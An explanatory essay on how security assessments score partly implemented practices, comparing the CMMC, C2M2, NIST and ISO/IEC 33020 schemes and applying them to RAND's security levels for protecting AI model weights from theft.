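# Graded and Met-or-Unmet Scoring of Security Practices, and What Each Shows About AI Weight Protection

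## Security levels for model weights and the two ways to judge a practice

Security assessors check an organisation's safeguards against a written list of practices, such as requiring staff to log in with a second factor, installing software updates within a set number of days, and having two people approve each change to sensitive code. They often find a practice only partly in place. Some schemes require them to record it as unmet, while others allow a partial grade. This choice now affects the companies that build the most capable AI models. In December 2026, outside reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels. Placing a company "just below" a level requires deciding how much credit to give for partly completed practices.

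Those levels concern a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of data and computing power as well as unpublished techniques; the report gives training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without training it. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy, and once a copy leaks, nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of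 a leading model, and arguably two.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND first sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security a system needs to stop operations in the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the figures below, which are upper bounds for a single operation.

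| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; or, for an insider, far fewer resources but real access |
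| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-grade institutions (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

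The steps between levels are large. From SL2 to SL3, the outside attacker grows from one person to ten, the attacker's budget rises a hundredfold, and dishonest employees count as a threat for the first time. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in one class because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND defined no half-levels, so a company "just below SL3" might stop most syndicates and no insiders, or most insiders and no syndicates.

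### Goals and benchmarks

Each level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal is to stop a particular type of attacker. The benchmark lists the measures that RAND, after consulting experts, estimated to be the minimum needed to reach the goal. At SL3, the goal is a system that can likely stop syndicates or insiders. The SL3 benchmark has several dozen items, including a few central storage locations for weights, an insider threat programme, and a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger.

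An assessor can inspect the list but can hardly observe whether the goal is met. Hired attackers can imitate a syndicate, and RAND asks for such tests at SL3, but no company can stage a billion-dollar operation against itself. The goals are also worded in terms of likelihood. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, while SL5 describes only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In practice, assessors therefore judge a level mostly by the list, with some trust that following it achieves the goal.

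Confidence in RAND's lists of measures should vary by security level. RAND identified 38 ways to attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each attacker class on a scale of 1 to 5. It generally placed a measure against a given attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the lists over further rounds of consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, and Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that protection against hostile states was still years away.

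A company can also leave an item undone and reach the goal another way. RAND allowed for this by offering the benchmarks as a way to notice organisations that consistently fall short of expert expectations, not those that achieve similar goals "in a slightly different way".

RAND's report gives no rule for scoring a measure that is half done. Every benchmark from SL2 upwards requires the organisation to have implemented all controls from the levels below, but the report never defines "implemented". RAND called the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform security teams' decisions. It borrowed some measures from the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors but expressly left out that scheme's assessment process. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the disclaimer in 2026. Omitting a scoring rule is reasonable in a planning guide,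 since a security team knows which of its own projects are unfinished, but it becomes a problem once outsiders use the levels to judge a company.

The report gives only partial and conflicting guidance on how to score a practice. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, each able to hold if the other fails. Testers must try each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system's security counts as having failed. But the same lists include a graded item on "zero trust", the design principle that a user or device earns no trust merely by being inside the network. This item uses a maturity model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. RAND asks for the model's "Traditional" stage at SL1, "Initial" at SL2, "Advanced" at SL3 and "Optimal" at SL4, so an organisation can satisfy the item without reaching the highest stage. RAND also warned that extra spending against one category of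 attack does not make up for gaps in another. That rules out averaging across the list, but it doesn't settle how to score a single unfinished item.

### Two kinds of verdict

A met-or-unmet judgment counts a practice as unmet unless it is fully in place. A graded judgment puts the practice on a scale that measures either implementation or management. An implementation grade rates how far the practice is in place, for example not, partially, largely or fully implemented. A management grade rates how well the organisation documents, resources, measures and maintains the practice.

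Suppose that 200 people at an AI company can access the weights, that the benchmark requires all of them to log in with a hardware key, and that 180 do. The practice is unmet on a met-or-unmet judgment. Its implementation grade would be partial or large, depending on how the scheme defines its grades. Its management grade could be almost any level. It would be high if the company has a written policy, a budget and a monthly count of the people who don't use a key, and low if one engineer hands out keys from a drawer. All 200 people might use keys even under that arrangement, and the practice would then be fully implemented but poorly managed.

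Many users of a graded scheme still need to know whether the company passed, so they set a pass mark, the grade at which a practice counts as satisfactory. If the pass mark is "fully implemented", the same practices fail as under a met-or-unmet scheme, but the grades record more about how they fell short. If the pass mark is lower, some unfinished practices pass.

### Four ways to be half done

"Partial" covers at least four different conditions, and RAND's detailed measures supply an instance of each.

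A practice may cover only some of the things it should. RAND's SL2 rules for storing and encrypting weights apply to every copy on the company's network, including any that a researcher has put on a separate server for an experiment. The company must either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. A speaker in *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that weights still sometimes sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that guards 19 of 20 copies has 95 percent coverage, but a thief can still steal the weights from the unguarded copy. RAND likewise says that otherwise comprehensive security does not prevent theft if less secure copies exist.

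A company may also apply a practice to all its staff but in a weaker form than the specification requires. At SL1, RAND accepts a password plus a code from a text message or an app as multifactor authentication. At SL2, anyone working with the weights, or with code that can access them, must use a hardware security key, and must use it again for any action more than a short period (60 seconds, in RAND's example) after the last check. A hardware key is stronger because it will not authenticate to a fake login page, whereas an attacker can trick an employee into typing a code into one. A company that gives text-message codes to its entire staff therefore fully meets the SL1 practice but only partly meets the SL2 one.

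Some practices work only some of the time. RAND's deadlines for security updates tighten with each level. At SL2, the deadline is seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems. At SL3, critical updates are due within two days and seven days respectively. A team that meets the deadline in ten months out of twelve has a practice of full strength and full coverage that lapses in the other two. Attackers can exploit a flaw long after a fix is released. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. From SL2 upwards, RAND guards against such lapses by having devices that miss a deadline lose access until they are updated.

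Finally, a practice may exist on paper but not in operation. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND considers it critical that nobody can get round this, whether through a "force submit" feature, by editing the files directly or through a known flaw. If a company had the rule in its handbook but kept a force-submit button for emergencies, its records might show two approvals on nearly every change, which would impress an assessor who sampled them. An attacker with one stolen account could still use the button to change the code without a second person's approval. For the same reason, RAND prefers, also at SL3, enforcing policies through software wherever feasible, such as by disabling USB ports, to instructing staff. Its cautionary example is the millions of emails meant for the US military's .mil addresses that went to Mali's .ml domain.

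Real cases mix these conditions. The LastPass flaw was a late update, and also a gap in coverage because the machine belonged to the employee. Distinguishing the conditions is still useful because an assessor needs different evidence for each: an inventory of copies, the actual login settings, dated update records over many months, an attempt to push a change through alone. The remedies also differ. A late update may arrive next week without anyone's intervention, while a forgotten copy of the weights remains until somebody looks for it. An assessor who records only "partially implemented" loses these distinctions.

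### What the grade is a grade of

A grade can apply to a single practice, a domain (a group of related practices, such as those for identities and access) or a whole organisation. These are easy to confuse because their scales look alike and use similar words.

RAND's levels are near the top of that range. Each level describes the whole system of defences around the weights, so an SL3 rating doesn't show which individual measures are strong. The rating also need not apply to everything a company owns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 on its weights while keeping its research ideas at level 2.

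Two older American schemes are often mistaken for grades of single practices. One is the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, or C2M2, which the US Department of Energy publishes for organisations to evaluate themselves. It has ten domains and grades each on four maturity indicator levels, from MIL0 to MIL3. The Department of Energy's *Version 2.1 Self-Evaluation Cheat Sheet* defines MIL0 as not having achieved MIL1 "in the domain", and the levels apply to each domain independently, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model*. An electricity company could hold MIL3 for access management and MIL1 for supplier risk. The levels are easy to mistake for grades of single practices because their descriptions mention practices ("practices are documented") and because C2M2 also grades single practices, on a separate four-step scale of implementation.

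The other scheme is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has four Tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) uses the Tiers to describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cybersecurity risk. It also lists security outcomes, grouped into broad Functions, narrower Categories and detailed Subcategories. In a companion guide on using the Tiers, NIST (2024) advises organisations to choose a Tier overall or by Function or Category, since this gives a better picture than choosing one for each Subcategory. Organisations use a separate instrument, the Current Profile, to record how far they have achieved a particular outcome. The lowest Tier, Partial, describes an organisation that handles security risk informally and case by case, not one that has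 partly completed a practice. An organisation can therefore be at the Partial Tier after giving all its staff hardware keys, or at the Adaptive Tier with 20 keys still to hand out.

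## The case for met-or-unmet judgments

RAND drew on Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Department of Defense (DoD) scheme for defence contractors. CMMC assessors make met-or-unmet judgments under a method that has the force of federal regulation. The name still includes "maturity" because an earlier design had maturity levels, which DoD has abandoned.

CMMC applies to companies that handle restricted but unclassified government information. Those with the more sensitive kind have had to implement 110 security requirements since the end of 2017, but DoD relied mostly on their own word that they had. Government assessors had checked only 357 organisations by October 2024, when DoD published the rule that set up the programme (DoD, 2024). A second rule (DoD, 2025) has allowed DoD to write CMMC requirements into contracts since 10 November 2025, potentially including an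 assessment by an outside firm (Gruden, 2025).

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has the 110, and Level 3 adds 24 more. DoD expects about 1 percent of contractors to need Level 3. The type and sensitivity of the information determine which level a contract requires. These levels do not correspond to RAND's SL1 to SL5.

### One requirement from start to finish

The company first decides which of its systems the assessment will cover and describes them in a security plan. Without an up-to-date plan, the assessor cannot complete the assessment. The assessor then works through the requirements one at a time, using the "assessment objectives" NIST wrote for each. An objective is a single statement that the assessor checks separately.

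The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* as of June 2026, allows three findings. A requirement is met if the company satisfies every applicable objective, and not met if the company misses even one. It is not applicable if it concerns something the company does not have, such as publicly accessible systems. An objective that does not apply counts as met.

One Level 2 requirement, for example, is to monitor and control remote access sessions, which are connections to the company's systems from outside, such as from an employee's home. DoD's Level 2 assessment guide lists four objectives for this requirement. The table pairs each objective with what an assessor might find at an imaginary contractor.

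| Objective | What the assessor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The company permits remote access sessions | A signed policy lets engineers work from home | Met |
| It has identified the types of remote access it permits | The policy names one route, an encrypted connection from a company laptop | Met |
| It controls the sessions | The assessor tries to connect from a private laptop, and the server refuses | Met |
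| It monitors the sessions | The server logs every connection, but it sends no alerts and nobody has read the logs for months | Not met |

The contractor has satisfied three of the four objectives, so the requirement is not met. If a satisfied objective scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, the finding is the minimum of the four scores (0), not their average (0.75). A contractor that let anyone connect from any machine, with no policy and no logs, would receive the same finding.

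Assessors can gather evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing systems. DoD expects most objectives to need a test, because an interview shows only what staff believe. The contractor's engineers, for example, might believe that somebody reads the logs when nobody does.

An objective can also fail because of paperwork. DoD does not accept drafts as evidence because they are not yet official and may still change. Suppose the contractor starts reading its logs, but its director has not yet signed the policy naming the permitted route, and no other final document names it. The second objective then fails, and so does the whole requirement, even though the connection works exactly as it will after the director signs. In a Level 2 certification, DoD lets the assessor re-evaluate a failed requirement during the assessment and, under certain conditions, for ten business days afterwards.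 That is long enough to get a signature, but probably not to build a monitoring system.

A met-or-unmet rule removes the middle grades, but assessors still have to judge where "met" begins. They decide how much evidence is enough, and when a company monitors sessions by hand, DoD suggests they ask whether it does so often enough for the level of risk. One assessor might accept weekly log reviews, while another might insist on daily ones.

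US federal agencies use a similar method on their own systems. NIST (2022) is the current revision of SP 800-53A, the guide for assessing their controls. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, the assessor judges each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" covers everything from a nearly finished safeguard to a missing one.

Before applying this method to RAND's lists, someone would have to divide the measures into objectives, because RAND did not. The SL3 rule that two people approve every update to sensitive code might have four objectives: the company has identified the sensitive code, two people approve each update, no "force submit" feature exists, and nobody can edit the files directly. A company that had kept its force-submit feature would fail the third objective and therefore the whole measure.

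### Where the rule credits unfinished work

The regulation gives partial credit for two of the 110 Level 2 requirements. In both cases the finding remains "not met". The credit affects only the company's overall score, which loses a set number of points for each unmet requirement.

One of the two is multifactor authentication. The company must require a second factor from administrators and other privileged users, whether they log in at the machine or over a network, and from everyone else who logs in over a network. A company loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication and three if it has it only for remote and privileged users. The second deduction is smaller because, according to eCFR, companies typically start with those users, who are few in number and more critical.

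The other is encryption of the restricted information. The encryption product must have passed a federal testing programme, known as FIPS validation. The validation covers the particular software or hardware that runs the algorithm, so using a well-regarded algorithm is not enough. A company with no encryption loses five points, and one whose encryption lacks validation loses three.

DoD gives credit for incomplete coverage in multifactor authentication and for a weaker form of the safeguard in encryption, and neither credit depends on a percentage. The multifactor credit applies only once the accounts an attacker would most want are covered. A company that required a second factor from 95 percent of its ordinary staff and none of its administrators would match neither of the cases the regulation describes, and it would have protected the less important accounts first.

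The regulation allows partial credit for these two requirements because they "can be partially effective even if not completely or properly implemented". That is surely true of many of the other 108. For example, the imaginary contractor's server blocks unapproved laptops whether or not anyone reads its logs. The regulation contains no general test for which requirements deserve partial credit, and DoD adopted the scoring from an assessment method it already used. The short list of exceptions is therefore weak evidence that partial completion is worthless elsewhere.

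Some incomplete requirements count as met. An "enduring exception" is a system that cannot feasibly comply, such as a medical device or a piece of test equipment, and the assessor must mark the requirement as met if the company has described the exception in its security plan. A "temporary deficiency" is a fault with a fix available or on the way, and the requirement counts as met if the company has a plan for correcting the fault and can show progress. DoD sets no standard limit on how long such a deficiency may last, but the fault must normally arise after the company has put the safeguard in place. A half-finished installation therefore does not qualify, although problems with a very small subset of equipment during a rollout can.

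Under these categories, DoD can count a requirement as met when a company did the work and then had a problem, but not when it has yet to do the work. A company that finished its encryption and then installed a security patch that caused the product to lose its validation may have met the requirement. Another that has been working towards validated encryption for a year and is nearly there has not, even though it might well be the more secure of the two on the day of the assessment.

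Several commenters on the 2024 rule asked for more flexibility, and DoD turned them down. Some wanted contractors to be able to follow a risk-based approach, in which other safeguards could compensate for a missing one, instead of a strict list. DoD replied that it must enforce the requirements uniformly and that NIST had already considered the relevant routes of attack when it wrote them. Others asked DoD to accept encryption that follows the federal standard but lacks validation. DoD replied that the requirement is NIST's, but added that delays in validation might qualify as a temporary deficiency or an enduring exception. One commenter suggested dropping requirements that many companies fail and lowering the required score for companies that had sufficiently reduced the risk in other ways, but DoD kept its criteria.

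DoD did accept a request to count properly managed temporary deficiencies as met, and wrote definitions of both categories into the final rule. It fairly consistently allowed exceptions it could define once for all contractors, and rejected those that would have let each company argue its own case to an assessor. A company can still get credit for an equally effective alternative safeguard, but only if DoD's chief information officer has already approved it.

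### The argument for a hard line

The security argument for this strictness is that an attacker needs only one gap, such as an unguarded copy of a model's weights. DoD also points out that information keeps its value when it passes from the government to a contractor, so a thief gains as much by stealing it from a small supplier as from the Pentagon. On this view, an average score is misleading because high scores for well-guarded places offset the low score for an unguarded one.

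The argument is strongest where the attacker can choose the weak point. If 199 of 200 accounts need a hardware key, an attacker who finds the remaining account can ignore the keys. The argument is weaker where safeguards work in layers. An intruder at the imaginary contractor would benefit from the unread logs, but would first have to get hold of a company laptop or defeat the server's checks, which provide some protection on their own. The regulation describes some missing requirements as having only a "limited or indirect effect" on security. The one-gap argument therefore justifies refusing to average across alternative ways in, but a requirement with a failed objective may still offer some protection.

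A stronger argument for met-or-unmet judgments is that people can verify them and swear to them. An official at the contractor must affirm after each assessment, and every year, that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. The company must keep its evidence for six years, a period that DoD set after input from the Department of Justice. In an outside assessment, the company also computes a digital fingerprint of the evidence, which the assessor files with DoD so that any later alteration can be detected. Years later, investigators can check whether a plain statement, such as that the company monitored its remote sessions, was true when the company made it. A statement that the company had "largely" implemented monitoring would give investigators and the company far more to argue about.

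Contractors choose and pay the outside firms that assess them. DoD estimated that 8,350 medium and large organisations would need such an assessment, and that the number carried out would rise from 135 in the first year to 4,452 in the fourth. With that many assessments by competing firms, an intermediate grade would give assessor and client something to bargain over. A met-or-unmet rule confines the bargaining to the boundary between met and unmet, which a written objective roughly defines, though the two sides can still dispute whether a weekly look at the logs counts as monitoring.

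The last argument is that a buyer must decide yes or no. A contracting officer cannot award part of a contract because a company has only part of its safeguards in place. Under CMMC, the officer checks whether the company holds the required status and cannot see the scores for individual requirements. For Level 1, the company's entry in DoD's database is "Yes" or "No".

A buyer who needs a yes-or-no decision can still get one if an assessor grades each practice and the buyer then applies a pass mark. CMMC's Level 2 method works partly in this way, turning 110 findings into a score. The buyer's need for a decision is therefore a good reason to have a pass mark somewhere. The case for applying it to each requirement depends much more on verification, because it is at that level that somebody can look at a server and say whether the company's statement is true.

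### What the hard line costs

The most obvious drawback of met-or-unmet scoring is that a nearly complete practice gets the same score as an absent one. A company with a limited budget also gets no credit for meeting three of the four objectives in a difficult requirement, so it might score higher by finishing an easier and less important one.

Defenders can reply that the record contains more than the finding. In an outside assessment, the assessor enters each objective's result in a DoD database and must document why the evidence for any failed objective was insufficient. Anyone with access to the database could therefore tell the contractor with the unread logs from the one with no controls. DoD collects this detail to learn which objectives companies find difficult and where assessors need more guidance.

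That reply answers only part of the complaint. Contracting officers do not see the detail, and self-assessments do not go into that database. Each objective is also scored as met or unmet, so a company that requires a second factor from 180 of 200 staff fails the same objective as one that requires it from none, and the difference is lost unless the assessor notes it. Reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" SL3, and "SL3 not met" alone would have left out how close they were. A met-or-unmet scheme can preserve this information only if the people who rely on the verdict can also read the findings behind it.

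A second complaint is that companies will narrow the scope of an assessment until they pass. The contractor sets the scope. As DoD explains in its overview of the CMMC model, the certificate can cover the contractor's entire network or only an "enclave", a separate part of the network where it keeps the restricted information. A company could therefore hold a perfect score for one small enclave while the rest of its network was poorly secured.

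However, narrowing the scope can improve security. If the restricted information sits in one small, well-guarded enclave, an attacker has fewer places to steal it from. RAND similarly recommends storing model weights in a few central locations at SL3. CMMC also restricts where a company can draw the boundary. DoD permits the company to handle the restricted information only inside the assessed scope, and a system counts as outside only if the company has separated it physically or logically. The company cannot change the scope during an assessment, and it needs a new assessment after any significant change to the boundary.

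Information can still leave the enclave, and an assessor who inspects only the enclave may never find a copy on a researcher's laptop. Graded schemes have the same weakness, because a company can also shrink its scope to earn a higher grade. A hard pass line probably makes the temptation stronger, since leaving out one noncompliant system can turn a failure into a pass. The remedy is to check that the scope includes everything it should, which partial grades would not do.

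DoD has been willing to limit what assessors examine, but not to relax how they judge whether a requirement is met. At Level 2, assessors do not test "specialized assets", such as test equipment and internet-connected devices, against the other requirements. The company must only document these assets and show how it manages their risks. Assessors also make only limited checks on a second class of machines, which could handle the restricted information but are not meant to. DoD acknowledged that it was accepting some risk with this second class to reduce the burden of assessment. At Level 3, assessors test both classes against all the requirements. A company can therefore meet every Level 2 requirement even though assessors checked some of its machines only lightly or not at all.

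The most serious objection to met-or-unmet judgments is that they encourage false declarations. If a company would lose a contract by narrowly missing a requirement, its managers have a strong reason to say they met it. Three commenters told DoD that nobody can maintain a perfect score and that asking officials to affirm continuous compliance was unreasonable. One feared that routine breakdowns could make the person who signed criminally liable under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government.

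DoD answered that a company can honestly affirm continuing compliance despite a newly discovered fault if it has a plan to correct it. At Levels 2 and 3, companies can also win contracts with a few permitted requirements unmet if they finish them under a remediation plan. DoD added that companies that already attest to meeting the 110 requirements should have no difficulty passing a Level 2 self-assessment, and any that do have difficulty were presumably wrong in their earlier statements.

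Experience before CMMC gives the objection only limited support. Contractors could already report a score below the maximum of 110 and list the work still to do, so an honest company did not have to claim perfection. DoD still concluded that the earlier assessment methods were inadequate, which suggests that the lack of outside checking mattered at least as much as the strictness of the standard. This evidence is not conclusive, because the old scores also rested on met-or-unmet findings.

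Outside assessment is the best reply to the objection, but CMMC does not use it everywhere. Companies assess themselves at Level 1 and for some Level 2 contracts, and the annual affirmation requires no supporting evidence at any level. Level 1 also has the strictest cutoff, since a company must meet all 15 requirements in full and may not use a remediation plan. A small supplier that has met only 14 must either answer "No" and be ruled out of the contract or falsely answer "Yes", which no outsider will routinely check. DoD can investigate, and its own assessors' findings override the company's, but this deters false answers much less than a required outside assessment would. The information at Level 1 is less sensitive, which limits the harm from a false answer. An AI developer that certified its own protection of model weights on a met-or-unmet basis would face the same temptation with far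 more valuable information at stake.

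## The case for grading how far a practice is implemented

Under CMMC, a company that meets three of the four objectives in a requirement gets no credit. It would get partial credit under C2M2, the Department of Energy's self-evaluation model, which grades how far each practice is implemented. The department developed C2M2 with the energy industry, but organisations in any industry can use it. Version 2.1, which the department published in June 2022, has 356 practices in ten domains. C2M2 is voluntary, and the department does not intend it for regulation.

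An organisation first chooses which part of its business to evaluate, such as electricity generation. People who know the security work there then meet with a facilitator, agree on a grade for each practice and enter it in a free software tool. They usually do this in a one-day workshop or a series of shorter online sessions. The Department of Energy recommends scheduling at least eight hours, or about 80 seconds per practice. The grades are therefore quick judgements by insiders rather than the findings of an investigation.

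### Four grades and the rules for choosing one

The table combines the Department of Energy's definitions of the four grades with the rule for which of them count as performing the practice.

| Grade | Definition | Counts as performed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Complete; the practice is performed as written | Yes |
| Largely implemented | Complete, but with a recognised opportunity for improvement | Yes |
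| Partially implemented | Incomplete, with multiple opportunities for improvement | No |
| Not implemented | Absent; the organisation does not perform the practice | No |

Participants may differ on what separates "largely" from "partially", so the Department of Energy gives facilitators a test. The facilitator asks how many actions remain before the group could call the practice fully implemented. If only one remains, or the group considers the remaining actions minor, the grade is "largely". If more than one remains, the grade can be either, depending on the number, but the department doesn't specify a cutoff.

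At the AI company where 180 of the 200 people with access to the weights log in with a hardware key, coverage is 90 percent. If the company only has to hand out 20 more keys, the group might count one action and choose "largely". But the last 20 people might be contractors who can't use keys until the company replaces their laptops, changes their contracts and upgrades an old login system. The group would then count three actions and might choose "partially", although coverage is the same. The test measures how much work is left, which may differ from how much risk is left.

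The test also fits poorly with the official definition of "largely", which begins with the word "complete". One C2M2 practice requires an organisation to establish and maintain a cybersecurity architecture strategy. If the strategy exists but nobody routinely updates it, the department suggests considering "largely". The organisation has done only one of the two things the practice requires, but the practice still counts as performed under C2M2. A CMMC assessor who treated maintaining the strategy as a separate objective would find the requirement not met.

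A second rule is that participants grade what is in place on the day of the workshop. They ignore planned work and work in progress, and they give no credit for things that have lapsed, such as a disaster recovery plan too outdated to use. For an unfinished rollout, the more sensible reading is that the 180 keys in use count and the project to issue the other 20 does not. A literal reading would give the rollout no credit at all, which would leave little for "partially" to describe. The group can record the project in its notes and change the grade when the work is finished.

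This rule makes C2M2 stricter than CMMC in one respect. A C2M2 group has to count a practice's faults when grading it, whereas a CMMC assessor can find a requirement met despite a temporary deficiency.

The third rule concerns practices that depend on others. In one C2M2 practice, threat monitoring triggers "predefined states of operation", which are operating modes the organisation has prepared in advance. An organisation that has not defined any cannot trigger them, so it should not grade this practice above "partially". The department lists 15 practices that depend on seven others, and tells facilitators to have the group grade the underlying practice first.

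A similar rule would suit RAND's measures for model weights. For example, a company that had never searched for stray copies would have no basis for grading its encryption "largely" or "fully" implemented. However, C2M2's rule covers only a small share of its practices, and the department specifies the consequence only when the underlying practice is completely absent. If that practice is "partially implemented", the group must decide the consequence for itself.

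C2M2 also deals with incomplete work by splitting some activities into several practices. At the lowest level, an organisation lists the equipment most important to its operations. At the next, it adds equipment an attacker could exploit, and at the highest the list must include everything. An organisation that has listed only its most important equipment can grade the first practice "fully" and the last one lower. Separate grades describe the gap more precisely than a single grade for "inventory" would.

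### How grades become a level

The Department of Energy awards a domain a maturity level only if the organisation performs every practice at that level and all lower levels. With the four grades numbered 0 to 3, a domain reaches a level when each of these practices is graded at least 2 ("largely"), regardless of the average grade.

The Department of Energy illustrates this with an imaginary organisation. The PROGRAM domain, which covers the overall management of cybersecurity, has two practices at MIL1, 13 more at MIL2 and nine more at MIL3, or 24 in all. The organisation has graded them as follows.

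| Grade | Practices in PROGRAM |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 3 |
| Largely implemented | 12 |
| Partially implemented | 7 |
| Not implemented | 2 |

The organisation performs 15 of the domain's 24 practices, so the domain cannot hold MIL3. MIL2 requires the two practices at MIL1 and the 13 at MIL2, 15 in all, so the domain holds MIL2 only if all nine unperformed practices belong to MIL3. If any of them belongs to MIL2, the domain drops to MIL1.

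Two other domains in the example, RESPONSE (incidents and keeping operations running) and WORKFORCE (staff), are at MIL0. In each, the organisation has graded at least one MIL1 practice "partially", and good grades at higher levels cannot make up for that.

C2M2 thus collects four grades but awards levels by a yes-or-no test, which a practice can pass without being fully implemented. If an organisation graded all 24 PROGRAM practices "largely", the domain would reach the top level with no practice fully implemented. If it graded 23 "fully" and one of the two MIL1 practices "partially", the domain would be at MIL0. The model document describes MIL0 as "practices are not performed", which would be wrong for that domain.

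The pass mark also affects the follow-up to the workshop. According to the Department of Energy's *C2M2 V2.1 PDF Based Self Evaluation Tool User Guide*, the tool's report ends with a list of every practice graded "partially" or "not". Practices graded "largely" appear in the detailed results but not in that list, even though the group has identified something to improve in each. A manager who used it as a to-do list would miss the strategy that nobody updates.

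The same thing could happen with a serious gap. Suppose an AI company's inventory of information omits one server that holds a copy of its model weights. A MIL3 practice in C2M2 requires that inventory to be complete. Adding the server is one action, so the group could grade the practice "largely", count it as performed and leave it off the list.

A large organisation may run several evaluations and want to combine the results into one. The Department of Energy gives the example of a natural gas company with separate production, pipeline and distribution businesses, which could report the lowest level in each domain, a simple average or an average weighted by importance. If the three businesses were at MIL3, MIL3 and MIL0 for access management, the lowest level would be MIL0 and the simple average MIL2. The average would conceal that one business is at MIL0. The department warns that a combined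 score can mislead and says the range of scores may be more informative.

### When "fully" means 86 percent

The international standard ISO/IEC 33020 also has four grades, but defines them by percentages. ISO/IEC (2019) wrote it for rating how capable an organisation's processes are, in any field. Assessors grade attributes of a process, such as whether it achieves its purpose and whether anyone plans and monitors it, rather than individual security safeguards. The car industry uses the same scale to assess how companies develop vehicle electronics and software, and VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026) reproduces it.

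| Grade | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15 percent |
| Partially achieved | Above 15 and up to 50 percent |
| Largely achieved | Above 50 and up to 85 percent |
| Fully achieved | Above 85 and up to 100 percent |

An attribute that is 86 percent achieved can therefore be rated "fully achieved". If the AI company applied these bands to the share of people using hardware keys, it would reach "fully" with 171 of 200 people, leaving 29 without keys. With 30 people using keys, it would still be rated "not achieved". C2M2 is stricter at both ends of the scale, because it uses "fully" only for practices performed as written and "not" only for those that are absent.

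The written definition of "fully achieved" is stricter than the percentage because it requires full achievement with no significant weaknesses. If a company guards 19 of its 20 copies of the weights (95 percent), one assessor could refuse the grade because the unguarded copy is a significant weakness, while another might rely on the percentage and award it.

Percentages also suggest more precision than most assessments can provide. An assessor can count hardware keys but can't measure whether a process is 84 or 86 percent "planned and monitored". VDA QMC describes each rating as a judgement. Percentages probably still help by giving assessors a shared idea of how much "largely" requires.

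The standard sets a stricter rule than C2M2 for turning grades into levels. To hold a level, a process needs a grade of at least "largely" on that level's attributes and "fully" on those of every lower level. Under C2M2, "largely" is enough at every level.

In the PROGRAM example, the two rules would give different levels if the organisation raised its nine unperformed practices to "largely", for a total of 21 "largely" and three "fully". Under C2M2, the domain would hold MIL3. Under the ISO/IEC rule, MIL3 would require "fully" on all 15 practices at the two lower levels, and the organisation would have only three. The domain could hold MIL2 at best, and only if both MIL1 practices were among those three.

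To keep climbing under the ISO/IEC rule, an organisation must therefore raise its earlier work above 85 percent. Under C2M2, it can go from MIL1 to MIL3 while leaving the same basic practice unfinished. A scheme that gives partial credit can still push organisations to finish, depending on its rule for awarding levels.

### What an organisation gains from grades

The simplest argument for grades is that they show progress. Suppose the AI company evaluates itself once a year, and the number of people with hardware keys rises from zero to 100 and then to 180. A met-or-unmet assessment would record "unmet" all three times. C2M2 grades might go from "not" to "partially" to "largely", and a board that had paid for the keys could see that the spending had some effect. The Department of Energy's tool can compare up to five evaluations side by side.

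Even with four grades, a large change can leave the grade the same. If the number of people with keys rose from 60 to 120, the practice might be "partially implemented" in both years. ISO/IEC 33020 partly fixes this by letting assessors split "partially" and "largely" into halves, at 32.5 and 67.5 percent. But the company would do better to report the number of people with keys, since it is easy to count. Grades are more useful for practices with no natural unit, such as having a good plan for responding to incidents.

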